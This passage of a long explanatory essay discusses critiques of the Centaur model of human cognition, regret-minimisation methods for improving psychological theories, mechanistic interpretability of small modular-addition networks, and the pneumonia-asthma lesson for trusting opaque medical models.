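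Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They describe turning it into a unified theory of human cognition as the next step, and don't claim that it is already a theory of the mind.

### Memory spans, reaction times and missing instructions

Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model had not faced severe tests, that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and that psychologists would learn nothing about theory from its success. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news article that Kritik Bakis republished, reports two of their results. In a short-term memory test, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. In a reaction-time test, the researchers could prompt it to respond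 in one millisecond.

The memory result is more informative than the reaction-time result, because the model's reaction time is only a number that it outputs as text, which is weak evidence of how long any process takes. A language model has access to all the text in its input, so nothing in its design limits it to remembering seven digits. Binz and colleagues could presumably correct both results by adding suitable experiments to the training data. The model would then give the right memory span, but this would not help explain why people remember only seven digits.

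Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the transcripts in three ways. In one version they deleted the instructions. In another they also deleted the descriptions of each trial, which left only the keys that the person had pressed. In the last they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever else the text contained. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives this order as "Please choose option A".)

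Centaur kept predicting people's usual choices. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or was told to output J, and on two when it was given only the sequence of keys. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on statistical cues, such as how often people repeat their last choice. But every alteration made Centaur fit the data significantly worse, so it was using some of what they had removed.

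The order to output J is a less decisive test than it seems, because the rest of the transcript came from a person who never received that order and sometimes pressed other keys. A model will predict this person's next choice better if it ignores the order. But a person who had received it would have pressed J from the start, and Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that can be described in words. The result therefore counts more against that claim than against the accuracy of the original predictions.

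Live Science asked the Centaur team about the study but had received no answer by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks could not refute the whole approach but did "shift the burden of proof".

A larger study offers a partial defence. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments. In the most revealing condition, they kept the form of each sentence but used placeholders for what the participant saw and the results the participant got. If the models had relied only on earlier key presses and the layout of the text, they should still have predicted well. Instead, they lost 75.7 per cent of the information they had learned and did worse than chance. This fits Liu and Ding's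 results when they removed the instructions, because the transcripts in that test still described what happened on each trial. It is harder to reconcile with Centaur's success on two tasks from key presses alone, though Liu and Ding had picked tasks on which it did especially well.

Oh and Gobet also found that on the main test, predicting new participants, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter Centaur if given enough extra trainable parameters. The eight models they compared most closely had nearly the same scores, from 0.509 to 0.537. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, the same models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones did better. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models predicted these new experiments better than the best model without fine-tuning. This is compatible with Centaur's success on new tasks, since Centaur is five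 times larger than any of the 14. But a good score on new participants is evidently weak evidence of how a model will do on new experiments.

### Predicting one choice and simulating a session

In all of these tests, the model predicted one choice at a time and received the person's real choice before predicting the next. Namazova and colleagues tested how Centaur behaves when it acts as the participant, with its own earlier choices in the transcript.

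The difference is easiest to see when people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. Suppose a person plays the first machine for 55 trials and the second for the next 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. If the same model plays by itself, it will stay with its first machine for all 100 trials, even if that machine stops paying out.

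Namazova and colleagues used a task of this kind. One machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the chances swapped after 50 trials. People in such tasks switch machines within several trials of the swap. Centaur shifted only weakly towards the other machine, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama shifted more clearly, although its trial-by-trial predictions had been worse than Centaur's. Those predictions were tested on choices simulated with a standard learning model, not on real people's choices. This makes the comparison of accuracy somewhat artificial, but it doesn't affect the finding that Centaur responded poorly to the swap.

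Centaur did no better on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. People have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and behaved more like people.

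Binz and colleagues had run simulations of this kind themselves, with good results. In the horizon task, people choose between two machines and have either one free choice or six. They explore more when they have six, since they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points in this task, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In the two-step task, its simulated sessions also varied as people's do. In some it made no use of the links between ships and planets, in some it used them fully, and in others it fell in between.

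Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task and found that Centaur did not reproduce the difference between having one free choice and having six. The two groups measured different things, and a model can earn about as many points as people without changing its strategy when it has more choices left. The findings could therefore both be right with respect to points, but they are harder to reconcile on exploration, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

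### Does Centaur work like a mind?

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) scored how closely Centaur's mechanism resembles the one psychologists attribute to people. LAPITHS is their framework for judging whether a model's human-like output comes from human-like processes. They derived four requirements from the standard account of the two-step task. A model should adjust its estimate of each option a little after every result, choose a ship by combining the chances of reaching each planet with the value of going there, hold information in memory during a trial, and have a limited memory. They judged that Centaur met only the requirement to hold information during a trial.

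This gave it 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It scored 0.37 for generality, because it can't see or move, and 0.96 for matching human performance. They gave structure half the weight, so the total was

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42.

When they varied the weights by up to 30 per cent, the total stayed between 0.32 and 0.51. The total depends more on how they judged the requirements than on the weights. For example, they failed Centaur on learning because its parameters stay fixed during a session. But each trial's result becomes part of Centaur's input, so its predictions can change after every trial even with fixed parameters. The requirements also come from a theory of how people learn, so a model that captured something the theory had missed would lose marks for it.

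Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that a model can fit human choices well without a human-like process. They gave five ordinary language models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, information about the rewards in the two-step task and had them predict 300 decisions without any training on Psych-101. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. The researchers had to estimate these scores by asking for each answer 150 times, and they warn against a strict comparison with Centaur. A bigger problem is that the models seem to have done well largely because they were given the reward on the current trial, which a person choosing between two aliens does not yet know. In a control that withheld this reward, two of the models scored 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than guessing.

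Their objection to another of Binz and colleagues' results is stronger. People respond more slowly when they are unsure, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for differences in response time better than the specialised models did. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that Binz's team calculated this uncertainty from Centaur's choice probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, the measure will track response times no matter what process produced the probabilities, so the result adds little to the evidence that Centaur predicts choices well.

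*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified "model of behavior" without cognition. It notes that the same method would probably work on any data with statistical regularities, including data that did not come from people. By Kaplan and Craver's criterion, the paper is clearly right that Centaur explains nothing yet, since nobody has shown which of the model's parts correspond to parts of the mind. Binz and colleagues could accept this, because they present Centaur as a first step. Its usefulness as a first step depends on whether psychologists can derive a theory from it.

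### Using a network to correct a theory

A network that predicts people's choices well can be used to estimate how predictable those choices are, and so how much a simple theory is missing, even if the network doesn't work like a mind. Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur for this and do not regard them as theories. They add that these estimates are trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment on which the model was trained.

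Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) turned this idea into a procedure in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. "Regret" here means an error a theory makes where a better prediction was possible. Researchers first train a network on a large set of choices, without building any theory into it. They fit a simple theory to the same data and list the cases where its predictions differ most from the network's. They then look for a pattern in these cases, add whatever the theory seems to lack, and fit it again. They repeat the comparison until the theory predicts about as well as the network.

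Researchers compare a theory with a network, even when they have people's actual answers, because the largest gaps between a theory and the data are often due to chance. Suppose that 100 people answer each of a million questions and that opinion on every question is evenly split. The share who answer "yes" will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 50, but on the most extreme question it will be off by about 25, so a researcher who studied the theory's largest errors would be studying random variation.

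Agrawal and colleagues expressed this in a formula. Let f be people's true tendency, g the theory's prediction, and y the observed answer, which is f plus random noise with variance σ². With E standing for the average over all cases, the squared gap between answer and theory is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The first term on the right is the theory's real error, which the researchers want to find. If they use the network's prediction h instead of the answer, they get

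E[(h − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²].

The noise is gone, but the network adds its own errors. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the network is the better guide when the last two terms add up to less than σ², which should happen once there is enough data to train it well. They could not check this directly because f is unknown, so they treated the network as good enough once it predicted better than the theory.

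This argument has a gap. If the network made exactly the same mistakes as the theory, h would equal g and the last two terms would add up to −E[(f − g)²]. That is always less than σ², so the condition would hold, yet the comparison would reveal no mistakes. The method can find only mistakes that the network doesn't also make.

Agrawal and colleagues tried the procedure on the Moral Machine, an online study in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not spare everyone. They used about 15 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simple theory gave each kind of character a fixed value, added up the values in each group, and subtracted penalties if saving a group meant swerving or if the group was crossing illegally. It had 22 parameters, compared with more than 3,000 in the network.

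The theory's largest error was on a choice between killing four people and killing a dog and three cats. More than 99 per cent of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill the people. The theory and the network both predicted the opposite, which suggested that something was wrong with the data rather than the theory. Comparing the theory with the network pointed instead to principles about how the two groups differ, for example in age or sex. Adding these principles to the theory closed much of the gap in accuracy. The procedure also suggested three subtler effects, including one the researchers called "criminal dehumanization", and they confirmed all three in new preregistered experiments.

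### Choices between gambles

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices between gambles, one of the oldest problems in the psychology of decisions. According to Oh and Gobet, the data covered about 13,000 problems, and the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories it was compared with had missed.

It also independently produced the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, which relates an amount of money to how much people value it. In a common version of the theory, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25x^0.88. A certain gain of £50 is then worth 31.3. Leaving out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, an even chance of £100 is worth half of 57.5, or 28.8, so people should take the certain £50. But a certain loss of £50 is worth −70.4 and an even chance of losing £100 is worth −64.7, so people should gamble to avoid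 the certain loss.

This was reassuring, because nobody had built the curve into the network. But a fixed curve gives £50 the same value whatever the alternative, whereas the network's predictions suggested that people's valuations depend on context in ways no theory had yet described. Oh and Gobet mention a similar result for a board game, four-in-a-row. A network trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players exposed systematic errors in a model of how people plan. Researchers could not have detected these errors from the raw data.

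### Centaur's own case study

The usual procedure needs a very large study for each new problem, since a network trained on a few dozen people would predict badly. Binz and colleagues avoided this by using Centaur as the network. They applied it to an experiment in which fewer than 100 participants judged which of two products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product. Participants knew that when an expert approved only one of the products, that product was the better one 90, 80, 70 or 60 per cent of the time, depending on the expert.

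The researchers first asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain people's choices. It proposed that people count approvals and, if the products are tied, follow the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L the probability that the model gives to all the choices. Lower is better. The formula did better than the three strategies in the original study, but its AIC was 181.7, far above Centaur's 72.5.

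They then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur most outperformed the formula. In these, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved it. People were evidently not waiting for a tie before they took reliability into account. The researchers therefore replaced the either-or rule with an average of two sets of weights for the experts,

w = σ(1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ)(1, 1, 1, 1),

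where σ (here unrelated to the noise) is a number between 0 and 1 that they fitted to each person. The first set represents following the best expert, since that expert outweighs all the others together. The second represents counting approvals.

Suppose that only the best expert approves of product A, while the two least reliable experts approve of product B. Product A then scores 1 and product B scores 2 − 1.625σ. A person with σ = 0.2 should lean towards B, which scores 1.675, and a person with σ = 0.8 should lean towards A, because B scores only 0.7. The new formula had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and anyone can work out its predictions by hand. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine the two strategies. The original comparison of models had suggested instead that people weigh the experts' ratings by reliability.

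### Letting a program search for the theory

The slow part of this procedure is finding the pattern in the failures. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call this the "method of staring" in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, and they used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to do it. In each round, a program fits the current theory to each participant and selects the choices that Centaur predicts clearly better than the theory does. Qwen3 receives these choices and the theory's code, then rewrites the code to account for them.

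The researchers started from three simple strategies for the product experiment and ran the search ten times from each. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.72 and the best was 71.73. One of the best programs and several others gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, much the same answer Binz and colleagues had found by hand. Oh and Gobet mention another method, GeCCo, in which a language model without fine-tuning writes theories as code. Its theories matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade models.

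Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) instead used networks small enough for people to inspect. Their recurrent networks stored information from earlier trials in one to four units. A network with one unit stores all of this information as a single number, so researchers can graph how each result changes that number.

Such a graph can be compared with a theory directly. In the standard model of learning from rewards, a person's estimate V of how good an option is changes after each reward r by the rule

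new V = V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.5, an estimate of 0.4 rises to 0.7 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.2 after a reward of 0. On a graph of the new estimate against the old one, this gives two parallel straight lines, one for each result. If the lines for a trained network curved, this would suggest that the person learns faster from some starting points than from others. A researcher could see this at once in a network with one unit, but hardly in one with billions of parameters.

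### More than a compressed copy?

Scientific regret minimisation does not guarantee that the amended theory describes how people think. The procedure ends when the theory predicts as well as the network, so any short formula that reproduced the network's output would also end it. If the network relies on a shortcut, such as people's habit of repeating their last key press, researchers may mistake the habit for a preference and add it to the theory, which would then summarise people's choices without explaining them.

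Centaur's own case study shows how little a good fit can settle. The formula that averages two strategies can also be written as a single list of weights:

w = (1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ, 1 − 0.875σ).

With σ = 0.4, for example, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. A person who combined two strategies would make exactly the same choices as a person who used only one and weighed the experts by these numbers. The original study tested a weighing strategy with weights fixed at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which may have scored worse simply because people differ in how much more they trust the best expert. The AIC therefore supports the new weights, but it can't show that people combine two strategies.

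The scores probably also make the formulas look somewhat better than they are. Binz and colleagues tested the amended formula on the same experiment that had led to the amendment. The AIC adds a penalty for each fitted parameter but none for the formulas that researchers tried and discarded. This matters more in an automated search, where the best of 30 runs will look good partly by luck. The average score of 80.72 is a better guide than the best score to the likely result of a single run.

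One remedy is to run new experiments, as Agrawal and colleagues did for the three effects in the Moral Machine. Their results did not depend on the network, because the experiments tested directly whether people showed the effects. But new data of the same kind would not separate two accounts that predict the same choices. To separate them, an experimenter has to change something that the accounts treat differently.

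In the product experiment, this could be the reliability of the experts. Suppose the experts were right 90, 60, 58 and 55 per cent of the time instead of 90, 80, 70 and 60. The best expert and the number of approvals would stay the same. People who combine counting with following the best expert should therefore choose as before, unless the change also alters how they balance the two, whereas people who weigh each expert by reliability should rely more on the best expert. The experiment could also record where people look, since someone who follows only the best expert has no reason to read the other ratings once that expert has approved one product and rejected the other.

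## Modular addition: a small network whose workings have been traced

Psychologists need new experiments to separate two strategies that lead to the same choices, because they can't inspect the strategies directly. Researchers who study an artificial network can read every number in it, change any of them and run the network again. This access was enough to work out the procedure that one small network uses to add numbers. Researchers have found it harder to establish what evidence would show that such an explanation is correct.

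### From memorising to generalising

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p = 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of these sums and tested it on the rest. For each pair a and b, the network scores all 113 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest score. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

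### Addition by rotation

The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two numbers using standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

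Two of the network's four attention heads help to supply these products. An attention head decides how much each input counts, and since that weight itself depends on a and b, applying it multiplies one wave by another. The last step uses a similar identity to give each answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or another multiple of p, which happens only when c is the right answer. The network does not need to compute a remainder, because the waves repeat every p steps.

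When p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1, each step on the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144, the position of 2. The score is cos 0° = 1 for c = 2, cos 72° = 0.31 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and cos 144° = −0.81 for 0 and 4.

With p = 113 and k = 1, the steps are so small that the neighbours of the right answer score 0.9985, and a little noise could put one of them ahead. Other frequencies have the same problem with different answers. At k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are those 8 places away, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. The network solves this by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer 8 places off scores almost 1 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would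 score more than 2.6.

### Evidence from weights, removals and training

Nanda and colleagues first found regular structure in the weights. The numbers that encode the inputs had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores across all of the roughly 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

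A network can contain such patterns without using them, so the researchers also removed frequencies from the scores. They measured the effect by the loss, the same kind of average score that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur, where lower is better. Removing any of the five key frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else from the scores reduced it by 70 per cent. When they erased the part of the internal activity from which the last layer reads the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that guessing would give.

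The algorithm also helped to explain the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed throughout training with only the five frequencies and without them. During the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its performance on new sums hardly changed. After that, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. The likely cause is weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the connection strengths, because the wave algorithm needs smaller strengths than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not generalise.

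This is weaker than a prediction made in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and apply them backwards, and Nanda and colleagues could not tell beforehand when the jump would come. The review also describes a stronger test by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. They predicted from this explanation that a network which had generalised would go back to memorising if trained further on too few examples, and then observed the effect.

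Four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights used the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why for a simpler network without attention, where the starting weights determine which frequency each unit ends up with. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that another simplified network learns frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest. Theorists can therefore now explain part of how the algorithm arises, as well as how it works.

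### The clock and the pizza

The addition table can be built from a few shared waves, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a network need not follow the formula literally. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already found networks that didn't. They called the procedure above the Clock algorithm and trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention and used the Clock. Others had fixed attention, which always gave both inputs the same weight, so they could not use attention to multiply.

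The networks with fixed attention also put the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two points. The direction of the midpoint from the centre depends on a + b, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm. Its score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor reflects how far the midpoint is from the centre. With p = 5 and k = 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2, and the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are further apart on the circle than 3 and 4. When two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is nearly useless. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one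 are usually not opposite on another. One such network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with a single circle and 91.4 per cent of the time with three.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same answers and both depend on a few frequencies, so removing frequencies would not tell them apart. A formula's close fit to a network's scores does not settle which algorithm the network uses either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that with p = 31, the Clock formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in scores produced by an artificial Pizza, and vice versa. Checking whether the right answer's score depends on a − b is more informative, because only the Pizza algorithm predicts that it does. Zhong and colleagues did this. They also compared the formulas on single circles from a network with fixed attention, where the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation and the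 Clock formula for 75 per cent.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher strength. Many networks used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 per cent of the four-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have come close. Others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. An explanation of one network may therefore not hold for another that does the same task equally well.

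### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a more general way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match, does the same for the second pair, and then compares the two results.

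To test this, researchers run the network on two inputs. Suppose the first input has a matching pair followed by a non-matching one, so the correct answer is no, and the second input begins with a non-matching pair. In the first run, the researchers replace the part of the internal activity that supposedly stores the first pair's result with the corresponding activity from the second run. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now treat both pairs as non-matching and answer yes, although its input has not changed. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output measures how well the algorithm fits.

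In the formal version, L is the network, H the algorithm and i a change to the network's internal activity. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)),

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes in the same way. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. This is Woodward's test applied to each step inside a network.

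Geiger's group had earlier trained a network on the pairs task. No set of its units matched the steps of the algorithm, but the steps appeared when the group rotated the axes along which they measured activity, making each new axis a weighted sum of many units. This adjustment seems modest, since a network need not store one result per unit, but it raises the question of how much the test should let researchers transform the activity to find a match.

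### Too many explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed that these tests can accept many explanations of the same network. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

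The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's activity, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, looking first for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. When each hidden layer had five units instead of two, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer spare units.

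These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The researchers also counted the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Two different algorithms passed every swap test, which is more worrying. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve this, because a rival may be only one unit larger.

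They also ask whether having several explanations matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations. That seems reasonable as long as the explanations agree on every case of interest, but less so if researchers have tested them on only a few cases and need to rely on one elsewhere.

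### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation may be as complicated as one likes, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, so the test can't distinguish between algorithms. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, mainly that the network is large enough, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, and that some state of each layer can produce each output. Under these conditions, a translation can in effect perform the computation that researchers credit to the network, by recovering the input from a layer's activity, calculating what the algorithm would do, and choosing a state that makes the network give that output.

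Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one test, a sentence introduces two people and later says that one gave something to the other, and a language model has to supply the recipient's name. With a complicated translation, the researchers perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models, whose weights were still random. When they limited the translation to rotations and similar linear changes, they came close to a perfect match only in a trained model.

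Allowing only linear translations would therefore rule out the absurd matches, but it could also reject a correct explanation, because some small networks don't store information linearly. Some recurrent networks that repeat sequences, for example, encode a symbol's position in the size of a signal, and a linear translation cannot separate that position out. The test also doesn't measure how close an explanation is to being right, since according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the standard definition counts an algorithm as either an abstraction of a network or not.

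### Explanations that generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes computational explanations worthless. They would say that a network implements an algorithm even when the translation is contrived, but a good explanation must also help people predict what the network will do in new circumstances. A child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing two judgements of sameness should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the algorithm did not describe what the child had learned.

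Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that this can work for networks. The researchers used linear translations to locate the algorithm's variables in a network performing tasks such as judging whether a price falls between two numbers. They could then better predict whether the network would succeed on variants of the task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

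The new cases must also differ enough from those used to learn the translation. Sutter and colleagues measured their matches on held-out examples, so their translations for random networks had already generalised to new sentences of the same kind. As with the predictive models in earlier cases, passing a test on more of the same data is weak evidence. They also note that their theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It may be impossible to learn from limited data, or it may fail on new inputs. In the pairs task, they could not learn a translation for an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Swaps for that algorithm came out right only about half the time, which they attribute to translations that were too small.

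The modular addition network accepts only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so researchers can run them all, leaving no unfamiliar sums on which to test an explanation of how it works. They can still test the explanation on other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a network that receives images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum, and found the same products of sines and cosines in its internal activity. This is good evidence that the trigonometric solution is not limited to one design, but Zhong's results show that researchers still have to check each new network.

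### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The swap test accepts contrived translations partly because it ignores how complex they are. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that takes complexity into account. They use an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some value. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the true accuracy.

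They tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied whichever number received the most attention. There are about 17 million possible lists, few enough to check one by one, so the researchers knew the networks' true accuracy.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
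|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three parts and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how each part works | 2 million | 70.2% |

Running the network on every list requires no understanding of it. The shorter proofs save work by using facts about the network to cover many lists at once. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guarantee weakens, because the proof must allow for the worst case in anything left unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together, as the two-part code does. Length alone would be a poor measure, because the shortest proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero.

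The guarantee also depends on how skilfully someone writes the proof. When Gross and colleagues left out one technique for limiting the effect of unexplained parts, the guarantee fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent, although the networks and the explanation of them were the same. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that nobody has found a better proof.

The main obstacle is small irregularities that look like noise. In practice they mostly cancel out and hardly affect the answers. But unless someone can show why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push towards the wrong answer. These allowances grow from one part of a network to the next. Gross and colleagues studied single-layer networks. In a large language model with dozens of layers, the guarantee could shrink to nothing even if the explanation were nearly complete.

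## Predicting disease: when an opaque model can be trusted

Researchers have traced the procedure by which a small network adds numbers, but nobody has done this for a network that reads X-rays or predicts who will die of pneumonia. Doctors still have to decide whether to act on such predictions. In two well-known cases, one from the 1990s and one from 2020, models did well on held-out patients but would have been dangerous in use. More recently, medical AI has done well in a large randomised trial. The question is what kind of evidence makes it reasonable to rely on a model nobody can follow.

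### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for those patients and cheaper. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

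The project chose logistic regression anyway. Another method in the comparison produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well.

Some invented numbers show how an accurate prediction could still cost lives. Suppose that 11 per cent of all patients die, that 6 per cent of asthmatics die with intensive care, and that 20 per cent of asthmatics would die if they stayed at home. In Pearl's notation,

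P(death | asthma) = 0.06, but P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.20.

A model fitted to the hospital's records will predict a 6 per cent risk for asthmatics. A test on held-out patients will confirm this figure, because doctors gave the asthmatics in that group intensive care too. If the hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below average, the asthmatics lose the care that kept their risk low, so using the model causes the distribution shift.

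An insurer could use the same model unchanged to predict how many asthmatics will die under existing care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for that purpose but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, such as by retraining them without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also survive more often because they receive aggressive treatment, and a network that had learned this pattern would recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could find its weight for asthma and change it.

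### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a more flexible model that people could still read. It gives each patient a score,

score = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

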